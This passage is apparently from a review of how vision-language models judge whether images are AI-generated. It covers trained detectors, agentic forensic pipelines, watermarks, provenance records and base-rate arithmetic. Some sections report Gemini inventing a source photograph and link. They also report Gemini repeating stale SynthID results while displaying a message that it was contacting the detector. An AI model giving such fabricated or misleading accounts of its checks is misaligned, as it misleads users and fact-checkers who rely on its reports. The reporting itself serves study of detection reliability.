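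All the fakes in training came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Mean accuracy on GenImage, whichected that generator and seven others, rose from 54.1% to 84.0%. On the seven unseen generators, accuracy averaged 82.7%, ranging from 95.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the training generator, to 66.2% on VQDM. The written analyses alone raised accuracy to 76.7%, and practice alone raised it to 72.4%.

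*ThinkFake* doesn't report separate results for real and generated images, but the model's sensitivity almost certainly rose, because a new threshold alone is very unlikely to explain a rise from 54.1% to 84.0%. If the two bell curves are equally wide, a threshold change could produce that rise only if the untrained model flagged fewer than one real image in 2,000. The researchers also froze the image encoder during training, which suggests that the encoder's output already contained useful evidence that the language model had not learned to use.

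It is less clear how much the reasoning contributed. AIDE, a conventional detector that writes no explanations, scored 81.7% after training on the same images. ThinkFake's entire lead came from Midjourney, where it was ahead by 19 points, and the two were about level on the other seven generators. A version of ThinkFake trained on the same data to give only a verdict would have been a better comparison.

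Two successors built on Qwen2.5-VL do report both kinds of image. The detection measures below are calculated from their published rates.

| Test set | Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeClue | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 9.1% | 18.1% | −0.43 | +1.12 | 45.5% |
| FakeClue | Fake-HR1, trained on examples | 57.1% | 0.2% | 3.1 | +1.4 | 78.5% |
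| FakeClue | Fake-HR1, after practice with rewards | 81.2% | 5.6% | 2.47 | +0.35 | 87.8% |
| FakeClue++ | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 26.6% | 3.8% | 1.15 | +1.20 | 61.4% |
| FakeClue++ | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 7.3% | 1.57 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| FakeClue++ | FakeVLM | 99.3% | 45.2% | 2.58 | −1.17 | 77.1% |
| FakeClue++ | FakeVLM-R1 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 3.40 | +0.04 | 95.6% |

Over two stages of training, Fake-HR1 improved on both real and AI-generated images. The gain in sensitivity came from the first stage, learning from examples, which left the model with a strong bias towards answering "real". The second stage, practice with rewards, removed most of that bias. Estimated sensitivity (d') fell in the second stage, though the first-stage estimate is based on very few false alarms.

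FakeVLM, the predecessor of FakeVLM-R1, had learned mostly from descriptions of flaws and reported flaws in nearly half of the real photographs. Zhu and colleagues added descriptions of real photographs to the training data and required the model to consider counterevidence. For each clue that an image is fake, FakeVLM-R1 must describe what a real photograph would show, and for each clue that it is real, what a fake would show. It also beat FakeVLM on both real and fake images in two outside collections. In MMFakeBench, for example, it correctly identified 98.2% of real images and 93.2% of fakes, compared with 93.6% and 89.2% for FakeVLM. Because the training data and the reasoning method changed at the same time, this comparison can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

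In *AIGI-Holmes*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn that models trained on written explanations may copy their templates without understanding the image flaws they describe. Their system therefore adds a component that looks for patterns between neighbouring pixels, and combines its prediction with the language model's.

Trained detectors of this kind have done poorly on fakes that people actually spread. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. FakeVLM caught 66.5% of the fakes but also flagged 49.5% of the photographs, for a d' of 0.44. BusterX++, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, had a d' of 0.39. Veritas++ did better, at 1.49. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model with its reasoning set to low, caught 60.0% of the fakes and flagged 1.6% of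 the photographs, for a d' of 2.41.

In the test, six specialised vision-language models averaged a balanced accuracy of 60.4%, compared with 73.1% for eight general ones. The test didn't include ThinkFake, Fake-HR1 or FakeVLM-R1. It also favours general models because they can recognise that a pictured event never happened, and some may have encountered the images before. But each of the six specialised models had averaged at least 9.6 points higher across eight older benchmarks, so high scores on those benchmarks are a poor guide to how well such a detector will do on new fakes in circulation.

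## Evidence from outside the image: forensic tools, watermarks and source checks

Inspection prompts and training help a model use what its image encoder already picks up, but they can't help when a picture has no visible flaw. A model that checks the lighting, texture and hands in such a picture will either find nothing wrong or report a flaw that isn't there. Any further evidence has to come from another source, such as a forensic detector, a watermark reader, a signed record of the file's origin, or the web.

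How much this adds depends on how good the new evidence is, and on how far it overlaps with what the model already sees. If a model and a detector draw on independent evidence, and the usual bell curves apply, the best possible combination of the two has

d'(combined) = √(d'(model)² + d'(detector)²)

If the model had a value of 1 and the detector a value of 2 (both invented), the combination would reach 2.24. With unbiased thresholds, balanced accuracy would be 69% for the model alone, 84% for the detector alone and 87% for both together. The combination would be 18 points better than the model alone but only three points better than the detector alone. A fair test therefore compares the combined system with both the model and the detector.

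### Seven detectors, seven auditors and a judge

A forensic detector returns a score for any image, even a kind it wasn't designed for. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* studies how language models can handle such scores. Its system runs seven detectors on every image: two for wholly generated images, two for manipulated faces and three for local edits. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a detected manipulation. The three local-edit detectors also produce a heat map of suspicious areas.

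In one worked example, four of the seven detectors flagged a genuine photograph of zebras. The four included both face detectors, although the picture contains no human face.

The first step after the detectors have run is to decide which results to keep. Each detector has its own auditor, a vision-language model that is given the photograph, the detector's score, its heat map if there is one, and a short "tool card" describing what the detector is for. The auditor must discard the result if the image lacks the kind of content the detector is meant to examine. It may also discard a score too close to 0.5, or a heat map that doesn't match any plausible edit. On the zebra photograph, the auditors dropped both face detectors. They kept RADAR, a local-edit detector that gave the maximum score of 1.0, because its hot areas neatly covered two of the animals.

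A judge, also a vision-language model, then receives the photograph, the surviving results and the auditors' reasons. Its instructions are to inspect the image first and then look for conflicts. The researchers assume at most one kind of manipulation per image, so an alarm for a wholly generated picture and an alarm for a local edit can't both be right. The prompt also includes a reminder that detectors raise false alarms and a list of signs of one, such as a heat map scattered over natural texture. GPT-5 rejected RADAR's alarm on the zebras because the hot areas followed the stripes, the other local-edit detector that raised an alarm had marked a different animal, and both whole-image detectors classified the photograph as real.

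The auditors don't always judge similar heat maps consistently. In a genuine photograph of a backlit cow, RADAR's heat map covered the whole animal, and its auditor accepted this as a coherent pattern. But when the map covered nearly the whole person in a face swap, the auditor rejected it as saturated. Both were false alarms by RADAR, and only the judge caught the first.

### What triage, prompting and the judge contributed

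The harder of two tests used 100 authentic and 100 manipulated images from collections that had not been used to train or evaluate any of the detectors. Only 20 of the manipulated images were wholly generated, so a hit here means that the system called a manipulated image manipulated. The d' and c below are calculated from the published rates, with the usual correction.

| System | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
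|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no language model | 100% | 93% | 1.13 | −2.01 | 53.5% |
| One Gemma 4 agent audits and judges | 96% | 63% | 1.37 | −1.01 | 66.5% |
| Gemma 4 auditors, Gemma 4 judge without guidance | 98% | 61% | 1.69 | −1.12 | 68.5% |
| Full system, GPT-4o throughout | 99% | 72% | 1.60 | −1.38 | 63.5% |
| Full system, Gemma 4 throughout | 95% | 53% | 1.53 | −0.84 | 71.0% |
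| Full system, Gemma 4 auditors, GPT-5 judge | 86% | 18% | 1.97 | −0.08 | 84.0% |

The researchers measure the effect of triage by comparing the single agent with the full Gemma system. Separate auditors lowered the false alarm rate by 10 points and the hit rate by one point. But the single agent also had instructions to check each detector's credibility, so the comparison shows the benefit of auditing in separate calls, not of auditing itself. The full system makes about eight model calls instead of one.

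Advising the judge about conflicts and false alarms cut false alarms by 8 points and hits by 3. On both this test and the easier one, the estimate of d' fell slightly and the criterion c moved towards zero. The advice was in effect a skeptical prompt about the detectors instead of the image, and like skeptical prompts about the image, it mainly moved the criterion. This helped because the system had leaned so heavily towards answering "manipulated".

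Replacing only the judge with GPT-5 made the largest difference, raising balanced accuracy by 13 points. With a threshold that favored neither answer, the all-Gemma system would have reached about 78% balanced accuracy at the same sensitivity (d'), so roughly half of the gain came from a less biased threshold. The rest would come from higher sensitivity, but with 100 images of each kind, the rise in d' from 1.53 to 1.97 could be due to chance.

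*Dissecting Agentic Forensics* concludes that detecting manipulation is nearly solved and that the remaining difficulty is knowing which detectors to trust. The high hit rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because when any of seven detectors can trigger an alarm, almost every image triggers one, including authentic images. GPT-5 reduced false alarms to 18% but missed 14 of the 100 manipulated images. It correctly flagged another 14 but credited a detector built for a different kind of manipulation.

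The language models clearly beat the fixed rule, but that rule is a weak baseline for judging whether they add anything to the detectors, because it kept every detector's threshold at 0.5. By the standard signal detection formulas, a rule with the same d' but no bias toward either answer would score about 71%, as much as the full Gemma system. This estimate is rough because the fixed rule had no misses. GPT-5 scored higher than 71%, but it also examined the images directly, and nobody tested it without the detectors, so it's unclear how much the detectors contributed to its score.

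### Choosing tools for each image

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with and without tools in *FACT*. They start from the observation that detectors have very different strengths. SDAIE, a detector that learns what camera photographs look like, classified every image correctly in a balanced test with pictures from Z-Image Turbo, but only 36% of images in the test with pictures from GPT-Image-1. Another detector, Veritas, scored 35% and 76% on the same two tests. FACT therefore lets a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, choose a tool for each image, read the result, and then call another tool or stop. The model can choose among five detectors and eight simple measurements of noise, texture, frequency and compression.

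The agent learned this in three stages. First, GPT-5.1 wrote instructions for using the tools and revised them in response to its mistakes, keeping a revision only if it raised accuracy on a separate batch of images. Qwen then learned to imitate GPT-5.1's investigations. Finally, Qwen was trained with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for each tool it used. The penalty lowered the average cost of tools by 11% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

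Two balanced test sets give quite different answers about who helps whom:

| Method | 3,200 images, 21 generator or source groups | 900 images, nine recent generators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no tools | 87.9% | 50.8% |
| Best single detector | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote of five detectors | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with tools and instructions | 89.4% | 75.1% |
| FACT, fully trained | 91.4% | 82.4% |

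On the broader set, GPT-5.1 already outperformed all the detectors and gained little from them. On images from recent generators, it was close to guessing without the tools and scored 24 points higher with them. This only matched a majority vote of the detectors and was slightly below the best one, so the language model added nothing to what the detectors provided. After training, however, the agent beat the best detector by 5.5 points.

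The tools almost certainly raised sensitivity. Without them, GPT-5.1 had an accuracy of 50.8% on a balanced set, so its hit rate was only 1.6 points above its false alarm rate. Even if it had flagged no real photographs, its d' would have been about 0.9, and a threshold that favored neither answer would have given an accuracy of about 68%. With tools it scored 75.1%, which requires a d' of at least 1.4 if the bell curves are equally wide. No prompt that only asked for doubt has produced a comparable change.

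One reservation is that the real photographs in both sets came from the same four collections, some of them built over a decade ago for research on image quality, so a tool might detect that a file is old or degraded rather than that it is real. This worry is less pressing because FACT scored 87.5%, against 78.4% for its best detector, on Chameleon, a public set of generated images chosen for being hard to spot. Another reservation is that a simple classifier trained on the same labels to combine all 13 tool outputs might have done as well as the agent.

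### Giving the model each detector's track record

*AgentFoX* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines GPT-4o's description of anything odd in an image with scores from four trained detectors, which disagreed on 43.1% of the images in seven public collections. Qwen3-32B, a text-only language model, weighs the description against the scores. It also receives records of each detector's overall accuracy, how reliable its stated confidence is, and its accuracy on reference images that resemble the one in question.

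The main test deliberately selects for conflicts between detectors. It samples evenly from all 16 combinations of right and wrong detectors, so each detector is right only about half the time and their votes alone are of little use. To do well, a system has to identify when each detector is reliable. AgentFoX scored 79.8%, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o alone and 69.1% for the best of three small networks trained to combine the detectors. Without either kind of record, AgentFoX scored 67.4%, lower than GPT-4o alone, even though it contains GPT-4o. The improvement evidently came from information about the detectors, which the language model's own judgement could not replace.

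The 67.4% accuracy should be read with some caution because the reported macro F1 is 0.703, and macro F1 can't exceed accuracy when every image gets one of two verdicts. Some answers were probably undecided and may have counted differently toward the two measures.

The detectors could also make results worse. On images that had passed through social media, GPT-4o alone scored 79.2% and AgentFoX 73.2%. On images recaptured from a screen or print, GPT-4o scored 68.8% and AgentFoX 64.9%. Compression and recapture damage the traces the detectors rely on, and the language model's answers still depended too much on the detectors' results. AgentFoX also took 27 seconds and about 25,600 tokens per image, which may be acceptable for a newsroom but not for a social network.

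### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a signal that the generator hides in the pixels as it makes the image. People can't see it, and a vision-language model can't be expected to read it, but a program that knows the pattern can. Finding the mark is strong evidence that a particular company's tools made or edited the image. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell that people had screenshotted and shared on several platforms. Google's watermark, SynthID, was still detectable and revealed the hoax. A missing mark doesn't prove that an image is real, because the generator may not add marks, or may not have added them yet when the image was made. If a share s of generated images carries a readable mark, and real images never do, then a negative result changes the log-odds of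 "generated" by ln(1 − s). With an invented s of 40%, a picture that had a 50% chance of being generated before the check still has a 37.5% chance after a negative result. Forgers can also choose a generator that adds no mark, so the check is weakest against deliberate fakes.

A signed provenance record is a statement attached to an image file that lists which camera or program made the picture and what edits followed. The best-known standard is C2PA, which OpenAI uses alongside SynthID. The camera or program signs the statement with a cryptographic key and includes a fingerprint of the image, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the picture has changed since. A valid signature from an image generator shows that the picture is AI-generated. A valid signature from a camera shows that the camera took the picture, but it could have photographed an AI-generated image on a screen. The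 record is stored in the file but not in the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't keep it, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. Most genuine photographs have no such record, so its absence isn't evidence that a picture is AI-generated.

### Google's SynthID portal

Google launched the SynthID watermark in 2023, but the public could not check for it until the end of 2025, when Google added a checker to its Gemini chatbot. A website, SynthID.com, followed on 7 October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as a way to identify content made with AI tools from Google or its industry partners. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) lists only OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao as partners, while *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Apple's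 models will follow "soon".

Novak uploaded an image made by Grok, whose maker is not a partner. The site detected no SynthID and reported that a partner's AI was unlikely to have made the picture, but that a non-partner's might have. That is accurate, but Novak expects many people to conclude from a negative result that the picture is real.

Positive results can mislead too. Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A false alarm rate can't be estimated from five cases, and a politician's denial is not proof. A phone or an editing program may have used AI for a small correction that the owner didn't think of as AI. The label would then be literally correct, because it covers edits, but a reader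 could easily take it to mean that the whole scene was invented. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence that an AI tool was used on the file than that the event shown never happened.

### Looking for the source

A web search can find evidence that inspecting the image can't. A copy of the picture from before the date in its caption shows that the date is wrong, and photographs of the same event from other angles make it more likely that the event took place. Searching works less well for generated images, because they have no original to find. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that an image is generated, since most private photographs, such as those of dented cars or spoiled food, aren't on the web either.

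Searches also return false claims. The image search tool Google Lens can show an AI-written summary above its results. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* gives several examples of these summaries repeating false captions on genuine footage, such as a viral video said to show asylum seekers arriving. Full Fact had already debunked the claims. Google replied that the summaries rely on search results and rarely "hallucinate", but a summary can still be wrong if the results contain the false caption. A model that searches has to judge which pages are reliable, just as the forensic judge has to do with detectors. In Full Fact's longer trial, some chatbots corrected themselves days later, but in several cases they kept giving wrong answers.

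A model may even invent a source. Novak had Gemini generate a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. When he uploaded the picture to Gemini again, it correctly identified the image as AI-generated or edited. But it also claimed that the original photograph, without Grimace, dated from March 2024 and showed the two men at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. Novak found no such photograph, and the link Gemini gave as its source showed the men shaking hands.

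### Trusting the tool instead of the image

Users usually get a tool's result through a language model, which can misreport it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, tested Gemini's SynthID checker with a real photo and video and an AI-generated photo and video. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked about the watermark, then uploaded another and asked again. Gemini repeated its first answer every time, so it reported a watermark in a real photo uploaded after a generated one. Before each answer, Gemini briefly showed a message that it was contacting the detector, which made the wrong answers look freshly checked. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and Lead Stories confirmed this in its own tests.

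The Intercept (2026) found a similar problem in January. Gemini's answer at first was that SynthID had identified a manipulated photograph as the work of Google's AI, but in a third test it gave the opposite answer about the same picture. Using a watermark reader outside the chat, such as SynthID.com, avoids errors introduced by the chatbot, though the detector itself can still be wrong.

A detector's score reaches the model as text in its input, and a score of 1.0 looks authoritative even when the detector is responding to a zebra's stripes. A debate between agents can repeat the mistake if both sides cite the faulty score. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* uses a prompt that asks the judge to doubt the detectors, but this has the familiar problem that doubt reduces correct detections along with false alarms. To measure over-trust in tools directly, a researcher could take images that a model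 judges correctly without help, attach a false detector score to each, and count how many verdicts change. Repeating the test with true scores on images the model gets wrong would show whether it can tell accurate scores from false ones or follows any score it receives.

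## Other generators, other kinds of image and realistic base rates

A method that works with one model can fail with another, even on the same test. *Cognitive Inception* reports that the Inception method raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the AEGIS videos by 15 points, with a false alarm rate of 8%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the same videos, the hit rate rose from 26% to 69%, but the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 42%. Balanced accuracy therefore rose only 1.5 points, and d' fell from about 1.4 to 0.7. Changing the generator or the kind of image can affect results just as much.

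### Seven generators and fifty real faces

*Beyond Generation*, a study from the University of Kent, varied the generator and kept the subject the same. The researchers made 50 portraits with each of seven generators, using the same set of prompts, and took 50 real faces from FFHQ. Six models judged the images one at a time. In a second experiment, each model saw a real and a generated face together and had to pick the generated one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

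| Generator | Six models, single | Six models, pairs | GPT-5.2, single | GPT-5.2, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | 80.6% | 83.6% | 87.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.4% | 85.7% | 84.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 66.1% | 64.4% | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 59.5% | 56.7% | 78.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 54.5% | 44.3% | 72.1% | 62.1% |
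| Gemini 3 | 50.4% | 43.6% | 65.8% | 80.0% |

The mean detection rate was 80.6% for Flux.2 Pro and 50.4% for Gemini 3, so results for the same six models depend heavily on which generator a test uses. The single-image trials included real faces, but the study doesn't report a separate false alarm rate, so d' and c can't be calculated. The 50 real photographs were the same for every generator, though, so the gap between generators comes mostly from the generated images.

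GPT-5.2 was the best of the six, with an average of 78.8% on single images and 82.5% in pairs. That looks like a small benefit from having a real face for comparison, but pairs are easier even for a model whose sensitivity stays the same. With equal bell curves and no bias, the expected scores are

single images: Φ(d' / 2)

pairs: Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a distance back into a proportion. If half of the single images were real, a score of 78.8% implies a d' of at least 1.6, which should give about 87% in pairs. GPT-5.2's gain was smaller than that, and it was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore gives no sign that a real reference face improved its judgement.

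In pairs that included one of Gemini 3's portraits, four of the six models mistook the real photograph for the generated one more often than not. Gemini 2.5 was right only 21.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A general bias toward calling images real or generated can't explain this, because the model had to choose between two faces. Gemini 2.5 evidently detected some difference between them but interpreted it backwards, perhaps because the photographs had more of the blur and odd backgrounds that it associates with generators. Telling such a model to be more suspicious would not correct this error.

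Models did not reliably recognise images from their own family's generators. Under the researchers' grouping, they averaged 61.2% on generators from the same family and 66.3% on others, a difference that could easily be chance. The grouping counts ByteDance's Seed 1.6 and its Seedream generators as unrelated, but treating them as one family would widen the gap. GPT-5.2 did better on Flux.2 Pro than on either OpenAI generator.

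A third experiment tested whether Google's invisible SynthID watermark affects detection by Gemini. After the researchers cropped the visible logo from 50 Gemini images, Gemini detected 90% of them. When they also disrupted SynthID, it detected all of them. The researchers suggest that the watermark may hide some of the flaws that models look for. However, the difference is only five images, and they disrupted the watermark by passing each picture through another image generator, which may have added flaws of its own. Detection rates near 100% also mean little without the rate of false alarms. Gemini detected 94% of another set in this experiment, which the study describes as the Gemini pool from the earlier tests, although the two Gemini models had scored only 40% to 80% on Gemini images in those tests.

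Fifty real photographs are too few to estimate a false alarm rate precisely. If a model flagged ten of them as AI-generated, its true false alarm rate on similar photographs could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Showing the model the same 50 faces repeatedly measures how consistent it is, but doesn't show how it would respond to other photographs.

### Harder images and ordinary processing

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) used a much broader collection, with 1.43 million images and 42 generators. They described each real picture in words and had several generators make a version from the description. They then applied the same quality filters to both, so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing that one group was sharper or showed different subjects. For the hardest part of the collection, they chose recent generators and pictures whose content and quality gave little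 clue to their origin.

The researchers tested 18 open vision-language models on this part without training or examples. The median AUC, the chance that a generated image scores higher than a real one, was 62.5%. It fell to 53.8% after processing such as compression, blur and resizing. At that AUC, even the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of only about 53% if the bell curves are equally wide. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest AUC on unprocessed images, 73.4%, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.9. Its d' was 2.42 on the portraits from Kim and colleagues' study, where it had four labelled examples.

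The generator that made an image affected detection much more than the image's content did. Averaged over 16 detectors of various types, the AUC differed by about 31 points between the easiest and hardest of seven open generators, but by five points between the easiest and hardest categories of content. A benchmark with many subjects and one generator may therefore be less varied than it looks. Reasoning did not help here either, as the two Qwen3-VL models with a "thinking" version scored five and nine points lower with it.

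Processing also led the vision-language models to flag more real images and miss fewer generated ones in every group of distortions, even though they had become worse at telling the two apart. Someone who tested the models only on compressed fakes would see a higher hit rate and might wrongly conclude that compression makes fakes easier to catch. Since most pictures online have been resized or compressed, false alarm rates measured on clean images probably underestimate the rates in everyday use.

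### The same model can lean both ways

Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.0% of real documents in *SynCred-Bench*, while the later Opus 4.8 rejected 68.2% of real portraits in the study by Kim and colleagues. The two tests also used different prompts, and only the portrait prompt included labelled examples, so these results don't establish that Claude is more likely to reject real portraits than real documents.

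A third test helps separate these explanations. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) gave seven vision-language models the same prompt, with no examples. Their 79 fakes come from 21 sources and include face swaps and edited photographs as well as wholly generated images. The 21 real pictures are selfies, portraits and casual photographs. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two studies, with d' and c calculated from the published rates using the usual correction.

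| Model | Test images | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Documents | 69.5% | 4.0% | 2.25 | +0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Portraits | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VendorBench-100 | 35.4% | 0% | 1.63 | +1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Documents | 55.3% | 2.2% | 2.12 | +0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portraits | 90.2% | 16.7% | 2.22 | −0.16 |
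| Llama 4 Maverick | Portraits | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | VendorBench-100 | 16.5% | 0% | 1.04 | +1.48 |

Opus 4.8 leans strongly towards "generated" in one test and strongly towards "real" in the other, so the model version can't fully explain the difference. The subject of the images can't either, because both sets of real images include portraits. The two tests also differ in prompt, labelled examples and image size. In *VendorBench-100*, 78 of the 100 images are no more than 256 pixels on their longer side, compared with 512 pixels for the portraits in the other test. Any of these differences could have changed how readily the model calls an image generated, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

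Sonnet 4.6 shifted in the same direction between portraits and documents, but by less. Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed. A prompt that asks for doubt might therefore help Opus 4.8 in one test and make it worse in the other. Anyone who plans to use such a prompt needs to measure the model's bias with the kinds of images and the instructions it will receive in use.

### How suspicious should a model be?

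The best threshold depends on how common generated images are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that a model finds some evidence x in an image, such as a distorted hand. The likelihood ratio compares how often that evidence occurs in generated and in real images:

LR = P(x | generated) / P(x | real)

If x is ten times as common in generated images, LR is 10. By Bayes' rule, multiplying LR by b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate, gives the odds that this image is generated. Answering "generated" risks a false alarm, and answering "real" risks a miss. "Generated" is the cheaper answer on average when

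P(generated | x) × cost of a miss > P(real | x) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the rule:

answer "generated" if LR > [(1 − b) / b] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half the images are generated, the threshold is 1, so the model should give whichever answer the evidence favours. If only 1% of the images are generated, the threshold rises to 99. A distorted hand that is ten times as common in generated images as in real ones would then fall far short of the threshold. If a miss is also 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold returns to 1.

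Under the equal-width assumption, the criterion that follows this rule is

best c = ln(threshold) / d'

For a model with a d' of 2.2, a threshold of 99 means a c of about +2.1. The model would catch only 16% of generated images and flag fewer than one real image in a thousand. Earlier sections called a low hit rate with a positive criterion over-trust, but here it is the best the model can do, given the base rate and the weights on misses and false alarms. Whether a model trusts images too much therefore depends partly on where someone uses it.

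### When one image in a hundred is generated

The share of alarms that are correct follows from the same quantities:

share correct = b × H / [b × H + (1 − b) × F]

The table applies GPT-4o's hit and false alarm rates on the Forensics-Bench images to 10,000 images, 100 of which are generated. Those rates were 0.56 and 0.02 with a plain question, and 0.86 and 0.49 with Inception. The last row keeps the sensitivity of the plain question but uses the threshold that is best when misses and false alarms count equally.

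| Method | Generated images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms correct | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "real" | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Plain question | 56 | 198 | 22% | 242 |
| Inception | 86 | 4,851 | 1.7% | 4,865 |
| Plain question, best threshold | 16 | 7 | 70% | 91 |

About one alarm in five is correct with the plain question, compared with fewer than one in fifty with Inception. Inception catches 30 more generated images but raises 4,653 more false alarms, or 155 for each extra image caught. It is worth using here only if missing a generated image is at least 155 times as bad as rejecting a real one.

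The 22% is approximate because *Cognitive Inception* rounds its rates. Its 2% false alarm rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, so the share of correct alarms could range from about 27% down to 18%. The 1% base rate is illustrative rather than measured, but *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calls it plausible for a general stream of online content. That paper also shows that the base rate can reverse a comparison between detectors. At a 1% base rate, 57% of the alarms from one forensic detector would be correct, compared with 13% of those from a combination of several detectors, because the combination raises over nine times as many false alarms.

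*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of generated images and flags 1% of real ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 94.5%, but at this base rate only about 48% of its alarms would be correct. If generated images were ten times rarer, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to keep that share the same.

Most of the tests in these studies have too few real images to measure such low false alarm rates. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms on the 21 real pictures in *VendorBench-100*, but its true rate could still be as high as 13%. If it were that high and the base rate were 1%, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. At the same base rate, a model with a 56% hit rate would need a false alarm rate below about 0.57% for at least half of its alarms to be correct. A researcher would need about 530 real photographs without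 a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was that low.

### An insurer and a chatbot

An insurer that checks photographs of damaged cars may have good reason to use a model that readily flags images as generated. Suppose 5% of the photographs are generated, paying a false claim costs $2,000, and checking a flagged photograph costs $40. The threshold is 19 × 40 / 2,000, or 0.38, so the insurer should check a photograph even when the evidence slightly favours "real". With the rates in the example above, replacing the plain question with Inception would cause about 30 more false alarms for each extra fake caught. The extra checks would cost about $1,190 and prevent a $2,000 loss.

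These invented figures assume that an alarm leads only to a quick check. If the insurer refused every flagged claim, a false alarm would cost an honest customer the full $2,000, and the threshold would rise to 19. An insurer using Inception would then deny payment to about half of the honest customers. The insurer can also limit checks to large or unusual claims. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating on high-value decisions because this can raise the effective base rate and so the share of alarms that are correct.

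By contrast, when someone asks a chatbot about a news photograph, often nobody checks the answer before the person believes it or passes it on. The share of these photographs that are AI-generated is unknown, but it is probably higher than among news photographs in general, because people are more likely to ask about pictures that look suspicious. Even if one in ten were generated, switching from the plain question to Inception would mean wrongly rejecting 14 more real photographs for each extra fake caught.

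Those false alarms can do lasting harm. If a chatbot calls a genuine photograph of a police beating AI-generated, the victim may lose evidence, the photographer may lose credibility, and the officers gain an excuse to deny what happened. *SynCred-Bench* says such errors can hurt people and organizations including journalists, institutions and holders of genuine documents, and warns against accusing anyone of fabrication based only on a detector's output. For news photographs, a chatbot should require strong evidence before it answers "generated". If the evidence is weak, it can say that it doesn't know and suggest looking for the original source.
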